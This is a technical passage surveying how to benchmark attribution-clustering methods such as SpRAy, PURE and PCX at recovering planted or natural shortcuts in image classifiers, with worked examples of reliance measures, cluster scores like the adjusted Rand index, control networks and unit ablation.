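The toy network A = ReLU(u1 + u2) shows how this affects clustering. Its original tagged image had the tag but no shape, like a backdoored image, whereas a Clever Hans image has both the tag and the shape. The table compares their attribution vectors with the clean vector (2, 0). It also includes a version of the network whose weight on the tag is only 0.5.

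| Tagged image | Attribution vector | Cosine similarity to clean | Distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | (0, 2) | 0 | 2.83 |
| Clever Hans | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 2 |
| Clever Hans, tag weight 0.5 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 1 |

A method that finds the backdoor may still miss the Clever Hans artefact, especially when differences between ordinary images also spread the vectors out.

A backdoor can also make a method look successful for the wrong reason. Anders and colleagues describe an existing detector called Spectral Signature, which takes the hidden activations a of all the images with one label and finds the direction v in which they vary most. It then gives each image the outlier score

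τ = ((a − ā) · v)²

where ā is the mean activation. They point out that this finds images that don't belong in the class and doesn't find the tag itself. Clusters of attributions could do the same. The blue 3s might separate from the real zeros because their shape counts against the label 0, even if the method gave the colour no credit. A Clever Hans artefact is therefore the better benchmark, and the one closer to shortcuts that occur by accident.

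### Measuring reliance

A network may not use a planted tag, and its accuracy on the training data doesn't show whether it does. Anders and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on two classes that differed along one axis. When they added a tag along a second axis to some examples of one class, the model's decision boundary tilted towards the tag. But the model classified every example correctly with or without the tag, so its accuracy didn't reflect the change.

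The direct test is to add or remove the tag and see how much the output changes. Let f be the network, h a function that adds the tag and g a function that removes it. Anders and colleagues define reliance, which they call sensitivity, in two ways:

S(insertion) = (1/N⁻) × Σ ‖f(h(x)) − f(x)‖, summed over the N⁻ clean examples

S(removal) = (1/N⁺) × Σ ‖f(g(x)) − f(x)‖, summed over the N⁺ tagged examples

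A shortcut that occurs naturally is difficult to remove from an image. An opaque watermark, for example, destroys the pixels underneath. An experimenter who plants the tag can keep the original images and compare the network's output on each image with and without the tag. This is better than comparing average outputs on separate groups of tagged and clean images, because the groups may differ in other ways.

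In the toy network, adding the tag to a clean image changes (2, 0) to (2, 2) and raises A from 2 to 4. Removing it again lowers A from 4 to 2, so both measures equal 2. They can differ widely when f is a probability. Suppose a classifier computes the score

z = −4 + 6 × shape + 6 × tag

where shape and tag are each 0 or 1, and the probability of the target class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Adding the tag to an image of another class raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.88. Removing it from a tagged image of the target class only lowers the probability from nearly 1 to 0.88, because the shape is still there. The tag adds 6 to the score in both cases. Measuring the change in the score, or logit, avoids this problem.

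The formulas also don't account for the direction of the change, so a patch that covers part of the object and makes the network less confident in the correct class also counts as reliance. For a planted tag, the experimenter should record whether adding the tag raises the target class's logit and by how much.

A natural feature can serve as a tag if the experimenter selects training images instead of editing them. Bender and colleagues did this with photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, choosing training images in which jets of water predicted the class. The classifier was 98.8 per cent accurate on test images with a jet and 93.4 per cent accurate on those without. The difference suggests that the classifier relied partly on the jet, but it could evidently recognise most boats without it.

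This approach doesn't provide tagged and clean versions of the same photograph, so Bender and colleagues used an image generator to add or remove features. A linear approximation of the classifier predicted that changing the water jet would flip 444 decisions. When the real classifier processed the generated images, 109 decisions flipped, and a second check confirmed that 92 of those edits had moved the intended feature in the intended direction. For another feature, the approximation predicted 309 flips, but 4 were confirmed. A classifier's reliance on a feature should therefore be measured on the real classifier. Even a confirmed flip may have another cause, since the generator can change other parts of the scene, a problem that pasting a patch onto a saved original avoids.

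### Varying the shortcut rate in Hide and Seek

Testing a method on one network with a planted shortcut shows only whether it works at one level of reliance on that shortcut. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the level by placing a solid block in a share s of each class's training images and training a separate classifier for each value of s. The block had a fixed position and a different colour for each class. They used CelebA (celebrity portraits) and COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes).

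The eleven rates ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. One sentence in the paper gives the number as four, but the reported p-values fit only eleven. With four rates, a correlation of 0.82 would have a p-value of 0.18, but the paper gives it as below 0.01.

To measure reliance, Tokas and colleagues used the accuracy gap:

Δ(s) = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on images tagged at rate s

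They then checked whether attributions to real concepts, such as "smiling", weakened as the classifier relied more on the block. Their own method hides the part of an image that shows a concept and records how much the predicted probability changes. They compared it with TCAV, which measures the output's sensitivity to a concept's direction in a hidden layer, and with three versions of PCBM, which trains a more interpretable model to imitate the classifier. For each method, they averaged the size of the scores over 26 concepts for CelebA and 103 for COCO-Stuff. The gap becomes more negative as reliance on the block grows, so if a method works as intended, its average score should correlate positively with the gap.

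| Method | Correlation on CelebA | Correlation on COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM, ResNet-18 version | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM, CLIP version | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM, SigLIP version | 0.66 | −0.63 |

The text describes these as correlations with clean accuracy, but the table's caption refers to the accuracy gap. The two correlations would be similar only if accuracy on the tagged images stayed roughly constant.

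Hide and Seek was the only method with a strong positive correlation on both datasets, but the accuracy gap makes this less informative than it looks. Let C be the classifier's accuracy on clean images and T its accuracy on tagged ones. A test set tagged at rate s has an expected accuracy of sT + (1 − s)C, so

Δ(s) = s × (C − T)

Even if the classifier were 20 percentage points more accurate on tagged images at every rate, the gap would grow from −2 points at s = 10% to −20 points at s = 100%. Part of the trend therefore comes from the number of tagged test images, and any score that falls steadily with s will correlate with it. Dividing the gap by s, or testing every classifier on the same fully tagged set, would remove this effect.

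The experiment also doesn't test whether an attribution method can find the block, because it only scores real concepts. A benchmark for clusters could reuse the same series of classifiers to test whether tagged and clean images separate more clearly as measured reliance increases. They should not separate at a rate of zero.

### Inserting patches into images of skin lesions

The accuracy gap uses blocks that agree with the label. A more demanding check puts the tag on images of the opposite class and counts how many predictions change. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) ran such a check in *S²COPE*, using a shortcut already present in ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images. Some benign lesions have coloured calibration patches beside them, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "benign".

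Xiang and colleagues' classifier describes each image by its similarity to a list of written concepts and applies logistic regression to those similarities. They inserted a patch into each malignant test image that it had classified correctly, and the classifier then got 74.9 per cent of these images wrong. They then used concepts such as "green circular patch" to find and remove 6,463 training images, and retrained the classifier. The error rate fell to 59.9 per cent.

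The first result is good evidence that the inserted patch affects the classifier, because the prediction changes while the lesion stays the same. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the link between patches and benign lesions, since any unfamiliar object might push some malignant images towards "benign". Xiang and colleagues report no control with a neutral object, such as a patch in a colour absent from the training images.

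The same question applies to the remaining error of 59.9 per cent. The filter had a precision of 95.5 per cent and a recall of 83.4 per cent. If those figures apply to the training images, roughly 1,200 images with patches stayed in the data, which might be enough to preserve the shortcut. The classifier might also react to foreign objects in general. The two error rates aren't strictly comparable, because each classifier was tested only on the malignant images it had classified correctly before the insertion.

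### Control models and control tags

Controls can separate these explanations and show whether a clustering method responds to a tag because the network uses it or only because the tag is visible. A planted benchmark needs the following comparisons.

| Network and tag | How the tag appears in training | Expected reliance | Expected clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, planted tag | Mostly in one class | High | Tagged and clean images separate |
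| Main network, second tag | Equally often in every class | Near zero | No separation by the second tag |
| Network with an uncorrelated tag | Planted tag equally often in every class | Near zero | No separation by the tag |
| Network without a tag | Never | Only the effect of an unfamiliar object | Little or no separation by the tag |

For the network with an uncorrelated tag, the experimenter adds the same patch to an equal share of images in every class. Anders and colleagues use this kind of balancing to repair networks. In their logistic regression example, they added the tag to some examples of the other class and continued training, and the decision boundary returned almost to where it had been without the tag. If a method still separates tagged from clean images in a network trained with the uncorrelated tag, it is probably detecting that the patch is present rather than that the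 network uses it.

The second tag also serves as a control, but within the main network. This is useful because two separately trained networks may differ in many ways besides their use of the tag. The second tag should match the first in size and opacity, and differ only in colour or pattern. It resembles the toy network's sky, which changed the activations but contributed nothing to A. Clusters of activations may well split on both tags, while clusters of attributions should split only on the tag planted as a shortcut.

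The network trained without a tag shows how much a patch disturbs a classifier that has never seen one. It also gives a baseline accuracy, which can be low for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Tao and Shokri trained ordinary networks on 50 drawings of foxes and cats without planted squares and tested them on separate drawings with the bodies removed. Average accuracy was only 58.7 per cent, although the animals could still be identified by their heads. A network trained with a planted tag could score just as badly on clean images because it had too little training data.

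The experimenter should also train several networks for each condition. When Tao and Shokri trained ten networks on the same 50 drawings, pairs of them agreed on only 56 per cent of test images, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. With 500 drawings, they agreed on 78 per cent. Some networks in a group may rely on the planted tag while others don't, so the experimenter should measure each network's reliance separately. A network that doesn't use the tag belongs with the controls, and failing to find the shortcut in it should not count against the clustering method.

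### Finding out which hidden units carry the shortcut

Even with all these controls, the experimenter knows only where the tag is in the input. The network may represent the tag in one hidden unit or in hundreds. A cluster could therefore separate the tagged images correctly even though its attribution vectors highlight the wrong units. Ablating those units would then test the wrong part of the network.

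Pairs of tagged and clean images offer a partial answer. For each hidden unit j with activation aⱼ, the experimenter can compute the average change when the tag appears:

dⱼ = average of aⱼ(h(x)) − aⱼ(x)

A unit with a large dⱼ responds to the tag, but its response may not affect the output. The same limitation applies to concept activation vectors, which Anders and colleagues use to find the direction in a hidden layer that best separates tagged from clean images.

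The model may also represent the shortcut in several directions. Bender and colleagues removed a single direction for the shortcut from their frozen representations and retrained a linear classifier. On Square, this eliminated about 53 per cent of the remaining error, compared with about 85 per cent when they trained the classifier on edited images. For a shortcut in portraits, the figures were 23 and 71 per cent. They attribute the difference to the representation spreading one concept over redundant directions. If so, an answer key that lists only the strongest direction would be incomplete.

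Bender and colleagues made a synthetic dataset called Sparse Numbers, in which each image contains on average four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. They trained an encoder network to recognise the numbers, so that each number would correspond to a direction in its activations. A sparse autoencoder then recovered such directions, and switching one off removed the corresponding number from a generated image while leaving its neighbours intact.

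In a two-class version of the task, the number 128 determined the label and the number 713 was a planted shortcut. Bender and colleagues ranked about a thousand directions by how many of the classifier's decisions each could flip. The directions for 128 and 713 came first and second, and all the others scored zero. The test is demanding because the method had to pick out the shortcut from many features that the classifier didn't use. However, the directions belong to the encoder, and the classifier was a separate network whose own hidden units remained unknown.

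An experimenter could close this gap by training a linear classifier directly on the encoder's activations. If an activation vector is the sum of directions vₖ with strengths cₖ, a classifier with weights w receives a contribution from each direction of

cₖ × (w · vₖ)

The experimenter could then calculate exactly how much 713 contributes to each prediction. But for a linear classifier, input times gradient with a zero baseline gives the same numbers, so the attributions would always be correct and the setup would test only the clustering. Testing the attribution method too requires more nonlinear layers between the known directions and the output.

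Another option is to specify the whole network, as in the toy example, where the weights show that u2 carries the tag. Tracr does this on a larger scale by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights, so each step of the program has a known place in the network. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow specified circuits, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are.

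Both were built for small tasks on sequences of symbols, so they suit methods for language models, such as ADAG and CircuitLens, better than PURE or SpRAy. An experimenter could write a program with one route for the real task and another for a marker token, then check whether the clustering assigns the right units to each route. A method that passes this test might still fail on a large trained network, where routes may share units or be duplicated.

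## Measuring whether the clusters recover the planted shortcut

After planting a tag and confirming that the network relies on it, an experimenter knows which images are tagged and which are clean, and can compare these labels with the clusters. Several scores measure the agreement, and they can differ widely on the same clustering.

### Precision, recall, purity and the adjusted Rand index

Suppose an experimenter collects 100 activations of one neuron, 20 of them on tagged images, and k-means divides their attribution vectors into two clusters.

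| | Tagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Cluster 2 | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of a cluster's members that carry the tag. For cluster 1 it is 18/22, or 0.82. Recall is the share of all tagged images that the cluster contains, which is 18/20, or 0.90. Each score is calculated for a single cluster, so the experimenter first has to decide which cluster corresponds to the tag.

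Purity measures the whole clustering. Each cluster takes the label of its majority, and purity is the share of images that this labels correctly, which here is (18 + 76)/100 = 0.94. This is less impressive than it looks, because 80 of the 100 images are clean, so a single cluster holding all of them would have a purity of 0.80. If only 2 per cent of the images had the tag, a single cluster would reach 0.98.

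The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by counting pairs of images. Let L be the number of pairs with the same label, K the number of pairs in the same cluster, J the number of pairs that share both, and N the number of pairs overall. Then

ARI = (J − E) / (M − E), where E = L × K / N and M = (L + K) / 2

E is the average value of J when images are assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. M scales the index so that a perfect match scores 1. In the example, the four cells of the table contain 153, 6, 1 and 2,850 pairs, so J = 3,010. The labels give L = 3,350, the clusters give K = 3,234, and the 100 images form N = 4,950 pairs. E is therefore 2,188.7 and M is 3,292, so the index is 821.3/1,103.3, or 0.74. With the single cluster, every pair shares a cluster, so J and E are both 3,350 and the index is 0.

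### How the number of clusters changes the scores

The next table shows how the algorithm groups the same 100 activations when it returns more or fewer clusters. In the second row, cluster 1 splits in half. In the third, cluster 1 stays intact and cluster 2 splits into three equal parts, one of which contains the two stray tagged images.

| Clustering | Precision of the best cluster | Recall of the best cluster | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
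|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, as above | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Tagged cluster split in two | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Clean cluster split in three | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| One cluster | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 clusters of one image each | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |

Splitting a cluster never lowers purity, so a method can score well by returning many small clusters. Recall has the opposite weakness, since putting everything in one cluster makes it perfect.

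The third row is the most likely to mislead. The method isolates the tagged images exactly as well as before, but the index drops from 0.74 to 0.18 because the labels treat all 80 clean images as one group. The network might recognise horses by their heads in some clean images and by their legs in others, so a low index can mean that the method found real differences for which the experimenter has no labels. To avoid penalising the method for this, the experimenter can compute the index with only two groups, the matching cluster and everything else, which brings the third row back to 0.74.

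A shortcut can also be split across several clusters, as the source tag was in Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse photographs. The experimenter can then merge every cluster in which most images carry the tag. In the second row, this restores recall to 0.90. However, both merging clusters and picking the best one make it easier to get a good score by chance.

### Choosing the matching cluster on held-out data

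Suppose a worthless method assigns the 100 activations at random to 20 clusters of five. Each cluster contains one tagged image on average, but in about 73 per cent of such clusterings, at least one cluster contains three or more and so has a precision of at least 0.6. An experimenter who reports the precision of the best-matching cluster would therefore usually credit the method with finding something.

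To prevent this, the experimenter splits the images into two sets. They use the first set to form the clusters and to pick the one that matches the tag, or to decide which clusters to merge. They then assign the images in the second set to these clusters and compute the scores using only those images. On the second set, the random cluster's precision would fall back to about 0.2, the share of tagged images overall.

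This requires a rule for assigning new images to clusters. PURE assigns each image to the nearest centroid, and PCX assigns it to the most likely prototype. Spectral clustering has no built-in rule, but the experimenter can assign each new image to the cluster of its nearest neighbours among the images already clustered.

The same precaution applies to every other choice that could depend on the labels, including the layer, the number of clusters and the clustering algorithm. Trying ten layers and reporting only the best result also makes a chance match more likely.

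### SpRAy on coloured digits

Anders and colleagues ran an early benchmark of this kind on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they made a dataset by giving about 20 per cent of that digit's images a distinctive colour and leaving all other images white. They trained one network on each dataset. To measure how much each network relied on the colour, they coloured every validation image and checked how far accuracy fell from its usual 98 to 99 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed for some networks but dropped to about 10 per cent for others, because they assigned nearly every image to the digit that had been coloured in training.

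They then applied SpRAy to the heatmaps of the affected digit, asked for two clusters, and calculated a separability score. This score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate given groups. For points xᵢ on a line, it comes down to a ratio:

separability = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²

μₖ is the mean of cluster k, μ is the overall mean, and the inner sum in the denominator runs over the members of cluster k. The clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10} score 40.5, while {0, 3} and {7, 10} score 2.7.

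The digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9 had high separability. For all of these except 1, accuracy on the coloured validation set was below 30 per cent, so SpRAy found a shortcut that the network used. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, so their low scores were correct. The network for 8 often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but its separability score was close to zero, so SpRAy missed the shortcut.

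The digit 1 showed the opposite pattern. Its clusters separated clearly, although the colour misled the network comparatively little. This could be a false alarm, or the network may have used the colour without it often changing the decision. A control network trained with the colour in every class would help distinguish these explanations. The risk of a false alarm is greatest with input times gradient, because a blue digit has no red or green, so its scores for those two colours are zero whether or not the network uses colour.

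Anders and colleagues did not report precision or recall. The separability score doesn't use the colour labels, so a high score shows only that two groups exist. The evidence that these groups are the coloured and white images comes from plots in which the two kinds lie at opposite ends of a crescent.

In another experiment, they used Spectral Signature, which works on activations and does not form clusters, to look for a small grey patch in photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random tagged image gets a higher outlier score than a random clean one. The area was 1.0 for a backdoor but barely above 0.5, the level of guessing, for a Clever Hans patch on 25 per cent of the aeroplanes. They concluded that Clever Hans artefacts require a closer look at the model. However, a network that ignored the patch would have given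 the same result, and they did not report whether this one, which was only 49.1 per cent accurate, relied on it.

### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

ImageNet has no labels showing which classes contain shortcuts, so Anders and colleagues used the separability score to guide their search. They ranked the 1,000 classes by their scores in VGG16, an image classifier, and examined the top 20, the bottom 20 and 63 random classes by hand for suspicious features. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good indicator of a suspicious class. In the other two sets, the ranking was close to random, and even the bottom 20 classes contained a few suspicious features.

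The search found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a second watermark and Chinese characters on cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequins in the class "stole", a kind of shawl. None of these had been planted, which makes them a more realistic test than coloured digits. But Anders and colleagues chose the correct answers by judging which features did not belong to a class. The ranking experiment therefore measured agreement with their judgement and did not show that the network relied on each feature.

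The best-separated cluster was not always a shortcut. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the separability score contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third-ranked of the 32 clusters contained bare male torsos, which often accompany swimming trunks but don't define them. An automatic rule that reported only the top cluster would have missed the torso cluster.

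How well the clusters separated also depended on the layer. For laptops and mountain bikes, where the suspicious features were a repeated product picture and a border, the clusters separated best on pixel heatmaps. For swimming trunks, they separated best in an intermediate layer. Anders and colleagues suggest that more complex artefacts separate in deeper layers. If so, a test at one layer with one simple tag is weak evidence of how a method would do on other features.

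### A reproduction with known answers

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, provide the recovery figures that the earlier work lacks. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on five datasets, each with a misleading feature whose value they knew for every image:

- In Squares, as in Bender and colleagues' Square, the background's brightness is a misleading clue to the square's.
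- In one set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise a smile, and the feature is the opacity of a watermark in the corner.
- In another set of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the feature is gender.
- In Camelyon17, the task is to find breast cancer in tissue images, and the feature is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- In Follicles, the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the feature is their size.

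Each dataset except Follicles, which was used unchanged, had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric version, the feature matched the class in 98 per cent of images, which left ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, the feature was evenly split in one class and had ten exceptions in the other.

The classifiers relied heavily on the simpler features. On a balanced test set, the symmetric Squares classifier was 51.1 per cent accurate and the symmetric watermark classifier 51.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. The classifiers relied less on the gender feature, with an average accuracy of 72.7 per cent across the four combinations of class and feature.

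Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to split each class by the misleading feature and reported the precision of each group. The recall and adjusted Rand index in this table follow from their counts. Each row covers the images in one class that have the stated feature.

| Images to recover | Number | Size of group found | Precision | Recall | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric: exceptions among bright squares | 10 | 11 | 82% | 90% | 0.85 |
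| Watermark, symmetric: exceptions among smiling faces | 10 | 12 | 58% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Watermark, symmetric: exceptions among other faces | 10 | 30 | 20% | 60% | 0.26 |
| Hospital, symmetric: exceptions among cancer images | 10 | 11 | 73% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Hospital, asymmetric: one hospital among healthy images | 250 | 299 | 65% | 77% | 0.12 |
| Follicles: small ones among growing follicles | 114 | 145 | 63% | 81% | 0.57 |
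| Follicles: large ones among immature follicles | 125 | 92 | 76% | 56% | 0.43 |

They obtained no usable groups for gender in either version, for the asymmetric watermark data, or for the healthy images in the symmetric hospital data. (One sentence in the paper lists the symmetric watermark data as the failure, but the tables give results for it and leave the asymmetric version blank.)

The third row shows why purity is a poor score for rare features. The group of 30 images contains 6 of the 10 exceptions and 24 other faces. The purity is 0.98, the same as it would be if all the images were in one cluster.

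The asymmetric watermark classifier got only 1 per cent of the exceptions right, so it depended on the watermark almost completely, but SpRAy produced no usable groups. Weak reliance therefore cannot explain the poor results for the watermark. One possible reason is that every portrait had a watermark and only its opacity varied. If the network uses the watermark in every image, it may be applying one strategy to different opacities, so the attribution vectors need not form separate groups. Delzer and Bender also suggest that ten varied images may be too few for a recognisable pattern.

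The table is also more favourable to SpRAy than an automatic test would have been. Delzer and Bender found that k-means, agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN almost never gave usable groups, and that DBSCAN did only occasionally. The reported groups came from people who knew which feature they were looking for and drew boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many layers and settings. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. There was no held-out set for scoring the groups, so some of the agreement may come from the search itself.

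UMAP plots separated the groups more sharply than plots made with t-SNE, but they often split the majority group into several pieces. Someone who didn't know the correct number of groups could mistake the pieces for different strategies. On the portraits, heatmaps that made sense to a person often failed to produce good clusters, while less readable heatmaps worked well on Squares.

Some clusters that did not match the planted shortcuts may have reflected other features the networks used. In the hospital data, SpRAy grouped images that had a black bar across them, all of which happened to be in the healthy class. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped portraits by background colour. These clusters count as errors when scored against hospital and gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bars or background colours and did not test whether the networks used them.

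### Using the clusters to repair a network

Many methods for repairing a biased network need to know which training images have the misleading feature, and clusters can supply those labels. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters attribution heatmaps and uses the clusters as group labels when it retrains the classifier. An improvement in the retrained classifier suggests that the clusters contain useful information, but it is an indirect measure of whether they recover the shortcut.

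Delzer and Bender found that a repaired classifier's performance can be a misleading measure of the clusters used to repair it. They repaired each classifier twice, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. On the symmetric Squares data, a method called RR-ClArC reached 79.6 per cent with the true labels and 86.8 per cent with SpRAy's, which were slightly less accurate. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest error, rose from 61.3 to 64.2 per cent with SpRAy's labels. The errors in those labels are unlikely to have caused the improvement. Delzer and Bender blame the validation set, which had only two images in each of the smallest groups, so choosing the best version of a repaired network was largely a matter of luck.

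### Heatmaps and hidden units in medical images

The prediction in the previous section was that pixel heatmaps would suit tags in a fixed position. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) provide a direct comparison in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They trained a ResNet-50 on the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion images, some of which naturally contain rulers, skin markers and coloured plasters. They also planted an artefact by adding a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some melanoma images.

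Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to the melanoma images twice, first clustering pixel heatmaps and then clustering the relevance scores of hidden channels. For each channel, they kept only the highest score over all positions, so location no longer mattered. The heatmaps produced a cluster for the black circle, which is always in the same place, but the ruler images were scattered across the heatmap plot. The hidden-channel scores produced clusters for both the circle and the rulers.

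This fits the prediction well, but the comparison is visual. Pahde and colleagues report no precision or recall for the clusters, so it is unclear how many ruler images the ruler cluster missed.

They do report scores for a method that finds affected images without clustering. They computed concept activation vectors from images with known labels, then ranked other images by how far they lie in each vector's direction. This generally worked better than ranking by the best single neuron, and the best layer depended on the artefact. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, it worked in layers near the output and failed in earlier ones. Because this method uses labels, its good results don't show that clustering would find the artefact without them.

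Pahde and colleagues also grouped hidden channels instead of images, by comparing each channel's relevance scores across the melanoma images. This method does use attributions, and it revealed groups of channels that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. A related method, DORA, compares channels by their activations and also found rulers. Since activations were enough to find the rulers, the ruler result is weak evidence that attributions help.

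Strong shortcuts were sometimes the hardest to find. Pahde and colleagues planted a timestamp in images of the digestive tract and static noise in heart recordings, and neither was a clear outlier among the network's concepts. If a network uses a shortcut for most images of a class, the shortcut is its normal behaviour. A benchmark that counts only outlying clusters could therefore give a worse score as the network relies more on the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues recommend PCX for such cases because it describes typical strategies as well as unusual ones.

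### When nobody knows what to look for

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which feature they hoped to find. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know which feature to look for. It examined explanations of single predictions rather than clusters, but clusters are built from the same kind of attribution scores.

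They planted one of three features in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the target class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the target class. They called a network spurious if the score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three features and every class. Networks with scores in between counted as neither, so every comparison was between a network that clearly used a feature and one that clearly did not.

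Three measures compare the explanations:

- Known-signal detection compares the spurious network's explanation of a tagged image with the correct answer, which highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' explanations of clean images. A high value is bad, because a user who sees only clean images would get no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' explanations of tagged images. A high value is bad, because the tag would look equally important in a network that ignores it.

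Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They tested four attribution methods, including integrated gradients. When the user knew about the feature, the methods could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. They also tended to raise false alarms. When the user didn't know the feature, none of the methods reliably revealed that the network depended on it.

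In the toy network A = ReLU(u1 + u2), the clean image has the attribution vector (2, 0). It would have the same vector if the network were A = ReLU(u1), which ignores the tag. With a baseline of zero, inspecting or clustering the attributions of clean images therefore can't tell the two networks apart.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only the predictions, and only one group was told about possible spurious features. Only the concept-based explanations helped people detect the problem, and only when people had been told about spurious features and the feature was visible. A heatmap highlighting a tag was evidently not enough to make many people reject the model.

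Clustering could help with part of this problem, because a user who clusters a whole dataset doesn't need to know in advance which images are tagged, as long as the dataset contains enough of them. Clustering revealed the black bars in the hospital data and the mannequins in ImageNet in this way. Someone still has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common, which is easy for a black bar and harder for a slight blur. If the dataset has no tagged images, clustering has the same limitation as a single heatmap.

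False alarms can still occur with clustering, so the control networks from the previous section are needed here too. Suppose the adjusted Rand index is 0.74 in a network that relies on the tag and 0.70 in one that doesn't. Nearly all of the apparent success then comes from the tag being visible. If the index in the second network were 0.05 instead, that would be good evidence that the clusters reflect the first network's reliance on the tag.

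### From planted tags to natural features

A common objection to planted benchmarks is that a coloured square is much simpler than the features networks pick up by accident. Delzer and Bender's results partly support this. SpRAy did best on background brightness and failed completely on gender, which involves hair, make-up, facial shape and many other details. But natural features weren't always harder to recover. In the cancer images, SpRAy recovered the natural colour cast from different hospitals with a precision of at least 73 per cent, whereas its precision for the planted watermark was 58 per cent in one class and 20 per cent in the other. How distinct a feature is and how many images have it seem to matter more than whether it was planted.

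Labels for natural features are also less reliable. Pahde and colleagues looked at images that ranked very high for rulers or pacemakers but were labelled as having none, and found that the labels were wrong. In the example of 100 activations, if the four images labelled clean in cluster 1 each contained a ruler, the measured precision would be 0.82 but the true precision would be 1. This can't happen with a planted tag, which is a good reason to keep using planted tags despite their simplicity.

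A planted benchmark also measures how often a known shortcut produces a cluster, whereas a user who finds a cluster needs to know whether the network uses the feature. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes have a shortcut, and a method produces a suspicious cluster for 90 per cent of them but also for 10 per cent of the other classes. It finds 45 real shortcuts and raises 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its suspicious clusters are correct, even though its recovery rate on a benchmark could be 90 per cent.

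Natural artefacts in ImageNet show that the difference matters in practice. Anders and colleagues took features that SpRAy had found and inserted them into every validation image from a set of 100 classes. The jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse, and the Chinese characters from the carton class also clearly reduced it. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, although its cluster was well separated and the heatmaps highlighted it strongly. The network may still have used the watermark a little without changing its decisions, but a user relying on the cluster and the heatmaps would have expected a much larger effect.

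Recovering a square planted in a fixed corner is some evidence that a method can find other features that are small, distinct and always in the same place, such as a watermark that is either present or absent. This result gives little reason to expect the method to find a ruler that can lie anywhere in the image, or to detect the use of gender. Experimenters can also test harder features, such as tags that change position or vary continuously in strength, and natural attributes. A method that recovers all of these is more likely to work on an unknown feature, but each suspicious cluster would still need its own test of whether the network uses the feature it suggests.

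## Ablating the units tied to a cluster

A cluster that recovers a planted tag contains the right images, but its attribution vectors may still highlight the wrong hidden units. Ablating the highlighted units tests whether they drive the network's behaviour on the cluster's images.

### From a cluster to a list of units

ADAG clusters neurons, so the experimenter can ablate a cluster's members directly. PURE and PCX cluster activations or images, so the experimenter needs a rule for turning a cluster into a list of units. The simplest rule is to take the units with the largest entries in the cluster's centroid. In the toy network A = ReLU(u1 + u2), the tagged cluster has its centroid at (0, 2), so this rule selects u2. CODEC's modes are already lists of channel weights, and Melander and colleagues take the channels with the largest weights. SpRAy scores only pixels, so the experimenter would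 first have to compute attributions for a hidden layer on the same images.

The largest entries in a cluster's centroid can belong to units that every cluster shares. Suppose a neuron sums three lower units and has two clusters, with centroids (10, 6, 0) and (10, 0, 6). The first unit has the largest entry in both centroids, and zeroing it lowers the neuron's activation by 10 on every image. Subtracting the second centroid from the first gives (0, 6, −6), so the second unit now has the largest entry for the first cluster. Zeroing that unit lowers the activation by 6 on the first cluster's images and does not change it on the second's. Subtracting centroids is therefore better for testing whether two clusters have different mechanisms.

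A unit with a negative entry lowers the target, so zeroing it raises the target. If you ablate it together with units that have positive entries, the effects can cancel, so it is safer to ablate the two kinds separately.

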